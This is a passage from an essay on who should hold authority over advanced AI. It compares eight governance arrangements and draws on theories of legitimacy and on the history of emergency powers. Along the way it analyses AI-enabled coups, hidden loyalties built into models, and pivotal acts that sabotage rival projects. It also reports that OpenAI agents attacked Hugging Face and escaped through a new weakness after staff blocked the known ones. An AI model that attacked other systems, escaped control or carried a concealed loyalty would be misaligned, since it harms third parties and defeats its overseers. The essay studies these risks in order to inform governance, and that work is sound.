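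Secret ballots and anonymous online meetings would partly protect them, though a government that controls the internet can often find out who took part. Organisers could begin with countries where people can speak freely and keep places open for the rest. Leaving out China alone would exclude roughly a sixth of humanity, and Beijing would have little reason to trust the result. This is a serious problem in the race between China and the United States, because Landemore and Tang need a witness whom both governments believe. It matters much less in the race among American companies, where a national assembly could set limits without Chinese members if Congress was willing to enforce them.

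## How authority over AI could be abused, and what could restrain it

The citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang propose could not enforce its decisions, while a small group with the first powerful AI might be able to enforce almost anything. The table compares all eight arrangements on the same five questions. For shareholding, it uses MacAskill's plan because Bostrom's would leave most of the power with the company boards and the home government.

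| Arrangement | Who decides? | By what right? | What can they order? | How do they enforce it? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 atomic authority | An international agency | A charter that members ratify | Who may mine uranium, enrich it or study atomic explosives | It owns the mines and plants, but governments must deal with violations | Undecided |
| Small group with the first powerful AI | The group, or the AI itself | None, apart from a claim of necessity | The closure of every rival project | Hacking, sabotage and perhaps robots | Nobody |
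| Company boards and trusts | Directors | Company law | A halt to training, a blocked release, a new chief executive | Legal control, if staff and suppliers cooperate | Whoever appoints the directors, though Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors |
| US project or controls | The president and officials, perhaps with an expert board | Elections and Acts of Congress, though lawyers dispute some of the powers | The withdrawal of a model, or the running of a national project | Courts, export controls and armed force | Voters |
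| MAGIC | Leaders chosen in some unspecified way | A treaty | A halt to advanced AI everywhere else | Member governments, through cloud companies and chip exports | Unspecified |
| Shareholding | Governments, with votes according to investment | A treaty and ownership | The AI's goals, its release, and how large a model outsiders may train | Trade bans and perhaps switches and split keys | Nobody can outvote the United States on ordinary matters |
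| Treaty ban | The United States and China | A treaty | Limits on training and research, inspections, the switching off of chips | Inspectors, sanctions, sabotage and air strikes | Other members cannot remove either country |
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot | Their resemblance to the public | The pace of AI development, if governments agree | Public pressure | Members leave when their term ends |

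### Power on paper and power in practice

A body with the formal authority to decide can still fail if the people or countries it depends on don't cooperate. OpenAI's directors were entitled to dismiss Sam Altman, but they needed staff who would stay without him. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved its plan in 1946 by ten votes to none, but the plan needed the support of the Soviet Union, which had abstained. MAGIC would have the same problem if the United States or China left.

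The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter whose legal basis lawyers still dispute. It could do this because a company that depends on the government's goodwill can rarely risk ignoring an order while it waits for a judge to rule.

The bodies with the most power to enforce their decisions are mostly the hardest to remove. Members of an assembly serve for only a few months, but a group that had wrecked every rival project would stay in charge for as long as it liked. The US government is the main exception, because it has an army and voters can still dismiss its leaders. This is a strong reason to prefer it to a private company or a council of two great powers. But voters can dismiss a president only if soldiers and officials would refuse to help one who ignored the election result.

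### Why rulers might stop needing other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, police to make arrests, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the power on. These people can refuse, stall or leak the plan, and their refusal can stop a ruler after the courts have failed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this last check.

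If AI could do the jobs of soldiers and officials, a ruler would need only the machines and the few people who ran them. Someone could take power by openly training AI to obey one leader, by secretly building loyalty to that leader into systems other people relied on, or by keeping the best AI abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy from everyone else. The leader could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

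Needing a large staff can protect against a coup, because any member might refuse and expose it. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, and one alarm would defeat it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If the plotters need only ten people, the chance is about 90%. The first figure exaggerates the protection because real soldiers watch what the others do, and many coups with thousands of participants have succeeded.

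Copies of an AI model are much more alike than soldiers are. If one copy is willing to help with a coup, most of the others probably are too. They do not always act alike. About 500 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack went ahead without them. Whoever trains the model would largely decide in advance whether its copies would help with a coup, a decision that a thousand people used to make for themselves.

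The argument depends on AI that can replace people in almost every job that matters to a government, including physical ones. A ruler without a large force of robots would still need human troops. Rivals with AI of similar strength could also resist, so the danger is greatest when one group is far ahead. Several of the eight arrangements would deliberately create such a lead.

### Which arrangements could use the safeguards

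One safeguard is to divide access, so that no single person or office can use the most capable models alone. MacAskill's plan does this by splitting the key to the weights among nine governments. A US national project could do it by giving Congress, the courts and an independent board their own access to the AI the president used, which would help them check what the president's staff told them. Companies could do it too, though each extra party makes theft more likely. Dividing access would defeat the purpose of a pivotal act, because the group attempting one relies on an ability that nobody else has.

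Auditors could also examine a model for hidden loyalties. They would need its training data and records of who had changed that data, because testing the model might not reveal a loyalty designed to appear only in circumstances its author had chosen. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could attempt this if their agreements allowed it. A secret national project would need the audits more, since fewer outsiders would be watching, but would probably find it harder to let independent auditors in. Auditors also rely on AI to read enormous records, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, and an audit would be of little use if that AI shared the loyalty it was meant to detect.

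Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders, such as helping to cancel an election. This would restore some of the check that human officials provide when they can refuse an order. Because copies of a model are so alike, training one model well could protect against a very large number of unlawful orders. But somebody has to tell the model what is lawful. Competent lawyers disagreed about the June letter to Anthropic, and a model would do no better with a case like that, so the rule would work best for flagrant abuses. The rule would also forbid most pivotal acts, since hacking into rivals' computers is a crime, so a group planning such an act would not train its model to follow the rule.

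An AI that can refuse its operators is partly outside their control, which conflicts with keeping it correctable. One compromise is to let it decline tasks but never resist being switched off or retrained. However, a would-be dictator could then retrain it to obey. The compromise is a much stronger safeguard if several independent parties must approve any retraining. MacAskill's consortium could require this, as could a national project with a board that has real power. A company could promise to do the same, but governments can pressure companies, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

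The treaty ban and the citizens' assembly share an advantage: neither would own any AI, so there would be little to divide or audit. But MIRI's draft treaty would subject American and Chinese military data centres to less strict inspection than civilian ones, and a general planning a coup would be most likely to use the military ones.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is a decision or distribution of power that later generations cannot undo. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime. Machines could keep carrying out a ruler's policies after the ruler died, an army of machines might never change sides, and a regime that led the world in AI would have little to fear from foreign powers.

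Lock-in could happen even if an authority starts with good intentions. Suppose that it has a 1% chance each year of falling under the control of people who would abuse it. The chance is about 26% over 30 years, and about 87% over the 200 years that Goertzel would give his AI Nanny. Voters who can remove the abusers can end a period of bad government, but if nobody can remove them, the first such period may be permanent.

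People who propose a directing authority often answer that it would be temporary. Soares expects his small group to hand over its power once the immediate danger has passed, and MIRI wants a ban only until people know how to control a superintelligence. The history of emergency powers gives some reason to doubt that the authority would be temporary.

### An emergency that lasted forty years and one that ended on time

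In March 1933 President Roosevelt declared a national emergency to deal with a banking crisis. The declaration was still in force in October 1973, according to the *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973) by the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency. That declaration and three later ones gave effect to 470 provisions of federal law that let a president seize property, restrict travel, control all transport and communications, and institute martial law. Most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency rule. Nobody in the government had a complete list of the powers until the committee's staff compiled one.

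The United States also had an emergency body that closed promptly. During the First World War, the War Industries Board set production priorities and arranged prices for raw materials. Its last chairman was Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American atomic plan. Fighting stopped on 11 November 1918, and later that month Baruch wrote to the president about the Board's work and how the armistice affected it (*Bernard M. Baruch to Woodrow Wilson*, 1918). In his reply, *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch*, Wilson agreed that the Board should stop work on 1 January and that permanent departments should take over any of its work the government still needed. An executive order abolished the Board on 31 December, and officials finished winding it up the following July, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

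The Board was easier to close than an AI authority would be. 1914-1918-online's *War Industries Board* points out that the Board often had to negotiate with industry because it could not simply give orders, and companies had little reason to go on cooperating after the war. Everyone also knew that the war was over, whereas an AI emergency would have no clear end. If ten years passed without a disaster, supporters could say that the authority was working and critics could say that there had never been much danger. The officials best placed to judge could lose their jobs if the critics were right.

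Wilson asked Congress to repeal the wartime laws, and the Senate committee found that only a food-control measure and the Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917 survived. Roosevelt used the 1917 act to close the banks in 1933. He was applying a law written for one emergency to another that its drafters had not imagined, much as the Commerce Department used export rules to control who could ask a chatbot questions.

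Congress has since tried to force regular reviews of emergencies. Under *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but the president is usually the person using the emergency powers. MIRI's draft does better, because its director-general's emergency changes would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, though the ban as a whole has no expiry date.

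### One central body or many smaller ones

Governments could try to limit the damage from a bad authority by having several authorities instead of one. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies. They considered international AI policy in general, from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons, not only runaway AI.

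A central body has more political weight than several separate ones. Countries take the World Trade Organization's rules so seriously that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental policy has no central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on a correction. Taking part in a central body also costs less, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send people to dozens of meetings.

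Central bodies are slow to build, however. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially long, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. Once it exists, a central body can also break or become useless when circumstances change. It may be cheaper to capture, because lobbyists have only one body to influence. But dividing authority among many smaller bodies doesn't guarantee protection, because powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to all of them.

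A central body must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. MAGIC and the treaty ban would both need strict rules and need nearly every major power to join, the combination that Cihon and colleagues consider least likely.

They warn mainly that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because a body that does little can still block a better one. They suggest regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which an institution's powers expire unless members renew them. Intelsat's members did something similar when they replaced their interim agreement after nine years.

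They also point out that a fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. That is true when the parts do the same job, such as several agencies that can each recall an unsafe product. But a single gap may be enough to allow runaway AI. If 30 countries each license their own developers and one does it badly, a dangerous project can go ahead there, however careful the other 29 are.

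### The case for having no directing authority

Some researchers think the search for a directing authority is a mistake. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and that models will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They say many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics overlook this by treating superintelligence as all-powerful. They want serious reform of existing institutions and a wide range of defences, and think resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, should become central.

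In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they prefer resilience to restricting models. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Its main techniques are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. If governments rely on controlling access and somebody then finds a much cheaper way to train models, the defence fails everywhere at once and no other is ready.

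Critics also expect the controls to keep growing. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, then approve each new release, and perhaps limit where researchers could travel. The next powerful technology would prompt the same demands. In the 1990s the US government imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking, which a directing authority in 1995 might well have prevented.

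Resilience spreads the work of defense across society. After the first internet worms, companies paid researchers to report flaws, wrote safer browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster, all without anyone rationing computers. Programs that find software flaws far better than an unaided person have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend such help to hospitals, schools and power grids, and would have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work regardless of who is responsible for an attack, and they don't give officials control over who may build what.

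Kapoor and Narayanan argue against a directing authority, but their proposals would still require a lot of government. They want Congress to pass laws and spend money, and they support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time. They admit that American governments have been bad at this kind of ordinary work, which is partly why a single dramatic order looks tempting.

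The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were replying to, thinks AI is different because a model can develop dangerous abilities before even its developers know about them. He concludes that the government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The events of July 2026 support his premise. But the models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had put the main one on sale, so a ban on selling it would not have helped.

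### Keeping AI in many hands

The argument about coups is another reason to avoid a central authority. If the danger comes from one group having abilities that nobody else has, many groups with similar AI can expose and resist anybody who tries to take over. A monopoly like MAGIC removes that protection by design. A pause can have the same effect if it stops only some of the leading companies, because the rest would extend their lead. Pausing all of the leading companies would let others catch up.

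Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, add that a few companies with similar outlooks will build AI that reflects a narrow set of moral views. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees persuaded the company to give up a military contract, but the employees had no vote, so managers could reverse the decision. The paper proposes organisations whose members vote on which AI projects to fund and who may use them. The rules and results would be kept on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan all worked at Algovera, a company that uses blockchains to fund AI research, so they had an interest in the paper's conclusion.

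### Why dispersed control might not stop a runaway system

Clifton and colleagues also make much of the case against their own proposal. Every voter who learns about a dangerous technique is another person who might leak it. Large groups often fail to act even when they know what to do, as with climate change. And an AI that ran its own organisation on a blockchain could earn money, buy computing power and be very hard to shut down, because no single operator could turn it off. They add that people might not be able to shut down an AGI on a company's own servers either.

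More developers also means more chances of an accident. If each of five developers had an independent 1% chance each year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 5%. With 100 developers, it would be about 63%. As with the unilateralist's curse, one developer can cause the harm even if all the others are careful.

Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of resilience involve people who misuse AI. Human criminals need time to plan, and they stop when they are caught or run out of money, so defenders can repair the damage and prepare for the next attack. A runaway AI might find new weaknesses faster than people could fix the old ones. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a new weakness soon after staff had blocked the ones they knew about. Those agents did not spread beyond anyone's control, but they were much less capable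 than the systems that worry people most.

Resilience would still help against a weak runaway system. Amodei fears that a group of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, and better defences at hospitals and small businesses would leave fewer to hijack. A directing authority can only prevent an escape. Once copies were running on a million ordinary machines, its control over a few large data centres would do little, and people would depend on the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan want to build now.

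The disagreement is mainly about speed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, and warns that drastic measures against one would make things much worse if AI behaves like earlier technologies. The newer essay takes AI that automates AI research more seriously, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. This does not contradict Kapoor and colleagues, but it suggests that a lot of AI research may consist of tasks that a computer can check.

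Many separate institutions could probably learn and adapt in time if several years passed between the first serious failures and a system nobody could stop. If that gap were only weeks, somebody would need the authority to stop the work before the failures began. That authority could be limited to halting training. A body that had this power but owned no models would be much less useful to somebody planning a coup than MAGIC or a national project, though it could still help an ally by halting only that ally's rivals.

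## What would make such authority legitimate

Even a body whose only power was to halt AI training would need a right to be obeyed. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish having the right to rule from legitimacy in the sociological sense, which is being widely believed to have that right. An institution can have either without the other.

If an authority has the right to rule, people also have a reason to follow its orders even when they disagree. A company that stopped a training run only when its own staff thought the run was dangerous would be treating the authority's order as advice.

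In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar applies these ideas to AI, asking what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. The head of the imaginary company Onus used an AGI to cure diseases, an excellent purpose, but nobody had given him the right to remake the world's health systems.

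### Consent, and the people a company never asked

John Locke argued that people are naturally free, so nobody may rule them without their consent. But hardly anyone has ever consented to their government. Locke replied that people consent tacitly by living in a country and enjoying its benefits. David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried onto a ship by others accepts the captain's authority because he hasn't jumped into the sea.

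The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives another example, from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the silence counts as agreement. It would not count if a window washer came in and made the same proposal, because he has no standing to ask.

AI companies have the consent of their customers, who accept the terms and can cancel, and of the employees and investors who chose to join. That is enough for a company whose decisions affect only those people, but someone who has never used a chatbot can't opt out of a runaway AI. *Alignment is not enough* therefore treats control by one company as at most a transition to a more legitimate body. It also questions whether such a company should force everyone else to stop, since that would be another unauthorised decision for the whole world.

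This argument can be taken too far. Carmakers change the air everybody breathes, but few people think they need each person's consent, and elected governments set limits on what they may do. Similarly, an AI company whose decisions affect everyone keeps the right to run its business, but it has no claim to be the sole judge of how much risk outsiders should bear, because they haven't given it that power.

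Democratic authorisation is the usual substitute for individual consent, but it weakens as officials gain discretion. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an unbroken chain may link voters to an official even when the voters have almost no influence on the decision. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 rested on such a chain. Americans elected a president, whose Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to control who could use a chatbot. Few voters can have had that use in mind, and the foreigners whom the order cut off were never part of the chain.

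### Doing better by obeying

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz returned to what he called the service conception, which instead bases authority on what obedience does for the person who obeys. On this view, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first person's directives than by working things out alone. The directives should be based on those same reasons, and they replace the second person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more thing to weigh.

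OpenAI already had a strong reason not to let its agents attack other companies, but in June its on-call staff judged an alert for themselves and let the run continue. A safety inspector with the power to pause training and testing runs might get such decisions right more often than the staff. If so, OpenAI should stop when the inspector tells it to, even when its staff disagree. If the staff reconsidered every order and obeyed only the convincing ones, they would bring back the mistakes that the inspector was there to prevent.

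Raz thought the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. This fits AI well, because several companies might each be willing to slow down if the others did, yet prefer different limits. They could all do better by following a single limit set by an authority, even if it was no company's first choice.

But the reach of this kind of authority depends on the company and the decision. The inspector would have it over a careless company but might not over one that judged risks better than the inspector did. It would cover pausing a training run but not deciding what AI is for. Raz also accepted that it is sometimes more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, as in choosing friends. Deciding how far people should hand their affairs to machines may be another example.

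The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a financial adviser has no right to demand obedience, even from a client who might do better by following all of the adviser's instructions. This objection is less troubling for AI safety, because a company that ignores a good inspector endangers other people, while a client who ignores good advice mostly hurts himself.

A case adapted by Thomas Christiano poses a harder problem for Raz's test. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it less effectively than anyone else they might appoint. He serves his own reasons by following their orders, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. A cruel world regime that prevented runaway AI would raise the same problem. People might have excellent reasons to obey it, but it is hard to believe the regime would have a right to their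 obedience. Some philosophers therefore add that an authority must be trustworthy or belong to a minimally just system.

### Being right does not make someone the boss

If people should follow whoever judges best, AI researchers might seem to have a right to decide how AI is developed. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the general argument for rule by experts, which is that political questions have true answers, a small group knows them, and those who know should rule.

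The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

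Estlund's other example is religion. Even if one faith were true and had correct views about what the law should be, that wouldn't entitle its members to rule over everyone who sincerely doubts it. He concludes that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many that are mistaken. He excludes crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others.

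AI researchers would struggle to pass this test. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund's reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, explains that people can reasonably suspect that a class of experts shares some trait that distorts its moral judgement, even if nobody has identified the trait. Critics can already suggest a few such traits in AI researchers. Many own shares in the companies they would be judging, and many entered the field because they thought powerful AI was worth building. Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) that no small group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values AI should serve.

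High stakes alone can't make authority over AI development legitimate. People who fear a catastrophe can object that asking for more is too relaxed, since a passenger who alone notices that the bus is heading for a cliff may grab the wheel without asking for a vote. But a believer who expects unbelievers to suffer forever thinks even more is at stake, and that gives him no right to rule them.

A passenger who warns of danger has a stronger case than AI researchers do, because the other passengers can check the warning by looking out of the window. AI researchers can make their own warnings easier to check by publishing their tests and letting sceptics repeat them. Over time, this might make their claim to know about the danger acceptable to nearly all reasonable people. It isn't yet, since Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who know the field well, doubt that AI will leap suddenly to superintelligence.

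*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a different reply to Estlund, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan agrees that expertise isn't a sufficient reason to give someone power, but he argues that incompetent people should not have power over others, and he would therefore take the vote away from badly informed citizens. That conclusion is very unpopular, but the principle can also be applied to AI. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so nobody is competent to expose everyone else to one. This gives some support to stopping developers, but not to letting researchers direct the world's AI. It also leaves open who should stop the developers.

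### Can nine countries bind the rest?

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of humanity. A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it, so the plan relies on trade restrictions to pressure the rest.

Agreement under that kind of pressure is weak evidence of consent. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about the World Trade Organization, which poor countries have little choice but to join. But they don't think an international body needs every state's consent, because requiring it would give tyrannies a veto. A government with no right to rule its own people can't give that right to anyone else. They also reject the demand for a worldwide democracy, because the world lacks the institutions and shared public debate it would need.

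They suggest three standards instead, and the more fully a body meets them, the stronger its claim:

- It does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no practical alternative would do much better.
- Its conduct matches its own stated procedures and goals.

They add a strong presumption that, to be legitimate, a body needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. Outsiders must also be able to get the information they need to judge the body and to challenge the terms on which it answers to people. They would presume a body illegitimate if it persistently refused to provide that information.

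The nine countries could do well on the second standard if their project slowed the race. Even then, a project with more members might bring the same benefit with a better claim to speak for the world. The third standard is impossible to judge in advance, but the draft treaty leaves out the rule requiring six founders to agree, which is a poor start. Consent is the largest gap, since democracies such as France, India and Brazil are outside the group. The presumption would count against the project until countries like these agreed to it.

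Accountability would be a problem too, even with careful reporting. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors but not to the people its decisions affect. The AGI project would answer mainly to the United States, which would win every ordinary vote. Countries outside the project could complain but would have few ways to penalise it.

There is also a reason to ask more of this project than of the institutions Buchanan and Keohane had in mind. They thought a lighter standard was reasonable partly because global institutions generally don't wield coercive power as states do. A consortium that controlled the first superintelligence might be able to force any country to do almost anything. It would be closer to a government, so an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons applies. If one state annexes an unwilling neighbour and then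 governs it justly, most people still feel the annexation was wrong.

How far the nine could bind others would depend on what they ordered. They may refuse to sell their own chips, as any seller may. They would also have a fair claim to stop a training run abroad that clearly endangered everyone, because no country has a right to impose that danger on the rest. Setting a permanent limit on other countries' models is a much larger claim, and the nine would need those countries' agreement, or would at least have to give them a real say in changing the limit.

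### Participation and results

Political scientists often distinguish between legitimacy that comes from people having a say and legitimacy that comes from the institution solving problems. Estlund thinks a good account of democracy needs both. Almost nobody would accept a government that replaced elections with coin flips, even though coin flips are fair in the sense that everyone has the same chance of affecting the outcome, which is zero. So people must care about more than fairness, and must also expect voting to produce better decisions than chance.

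Good results aren't enough to make authority legitimate either. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury was wrong. The verdict binds him because trials tend to reach the right answer by a method that people with very different views can accept. Trials don't have to be the most accurate method possible, and within limits a verdict binds even when it is mistaken.

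A global citizens' assembly with 100 seats filled by lottery would give each of the world's 8 billion people an equal chance of taking part, about one in 80 million. Equal chances alone do not make an assembly legitimate, so its legitimacy must depend largely on what its members do once they meet. If they hear opposing experts and argue the matter through, the assembly gains a legitimacy something like a jury's.

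Results are an especially weak basis for authority over runaway AI, because there would be so few of them. People can judge courts partly by their results, since courts handle thousands of cases and some wrongful convictions come to light. An AI authority might face one decisive test, or none, so it would have to rely more on participation than most institutions do.

### Disagreements about values and about the danger

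People may disagree about an AI authority because they want different things or because they expect different futures. Two people who both want to save as many lives as possible will disagree about a 30-year ban if one puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 10% and the other at 0.1%, though better evidence could lead them to agree.

Two people might agree that the chance of runaway AI is 1% and still disagree about whether an institution should have the power to restrict AI research. One may think that nobody should be punished for doing research, however many lives that might save. The other may give great weight to generations not yet born. More tests on AI models won't settle this disagreement, and researchers have no special standing to settle it for everyone else. Settling it legitimately requires a procedure that each side can accept even when it loses.

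People disagree about how soon a catastrophe might happen as well as how large the risk is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If that risk is spread evenly over 50 years, it is about 0.2% a year, so spending two years negotiating a treaty would mean running a risk of about 0.4%. If the whole risk falls within the next two years, the same negotiations would mean running the full 10%. Someone who wants to act without consent therefore has to show that the danger is near as well as large.

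### How long an emergency can excuse missing consent

Estlund's idea of normative consent might help justify an emergency authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that if people would have been wrong to refuse their consent when asked, the authority can bind them as if they had agreed, because people shouldn't escape a duty by behaving badly. His example is a society without courts, where some people devise a decent system of jury trials. He thinks it would be wrong for others to reject its authority.

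Normative consent offers less support than it seems to for a small group planning to stop all other AI projects. Estlund finds it plausible as a basis for authority, but not for coercion or other invasive acts, and wrecking a rival's computers is invasive. Normative consent also requires that refusing to consent be wrong, and someone who has looked at the evidence and reasonably thinks the danger is small does nothing wrong by refusing.

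Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception to their standards in extraordinary circumstances. A body that fails one or two of these standards might still be legitimate if there is no practical alternative, if doing without the body would be bad enough, and if there is reason to believe that it can and will correct the failure. The third condition helps limit how long the exception lasts. A body that acts without consent for lack of time should start seeking consent immediately.

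An emergency should excuse acting without approval only for as long as it would take to seek that approval, even if the danger lasts much longer. An official acting alone might reasonably halt a training run for a few days. A legislature can meet within weeks, so after that the halt should need its approval. A treaty may take a year or more, but governments could agree on temporary rules in the meantime. At each stage, the power should end unless someone other than its holder renews it. Otherwise it could persist like the US national emergency declared in 1933, which was still in force 40 years later.

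By this standard, the Commerce Department may have been justified in acting within hours in June if officials believed that Anthropic's models were about to help someone carry out a serious attack. They had much less excuse for not having published their evidence by the time they eased the controls two and a half weeks later. Soares's plan does worse because it sets no deadline for asking anyone.

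### What the polls measure

Surveys show wide support for caution, though much depends on the wording. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Because the first option included data security, some of the 80% may have chosen it out of concern for privacy rather than fear of losing control of AI.

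The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI that autumn. In the survey, 64% thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The 64% combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who would never accept one, and these groups would want very different institutions. The 63% support for a pause that Austin cited is also hard to interpret, since some people oppose new data centres only because of their electricity bills.

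People agree less about who should be in charge. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 47% did not. These figures are a difficulty for MIRI's draft treaty, which would give the only two seats on its council to the United States and China. They don't show that people want the EU to govern the world's AI, because Pew didn't ask who should have the final say.

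Even overwhelming support in a poll would not authorise anyone to act. A poll measures what people believe, so it is evidence of legitimacy only in the sociological sense. Estlund argues that nobody can consent to something without realising it, and people who answer a survey don't think they are handing over power. A patient who tells a pollster that she trusts surgeons has not agreed to an operation. Survey questions also usually don't specify who would give the orders, what those orders could cover, or how anyone could later withdraw their support.

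A referendum can provide much of this. When Irish voters removed the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, they had heard months of argument and knew exactly which words they were voting on and that the result would change the law.
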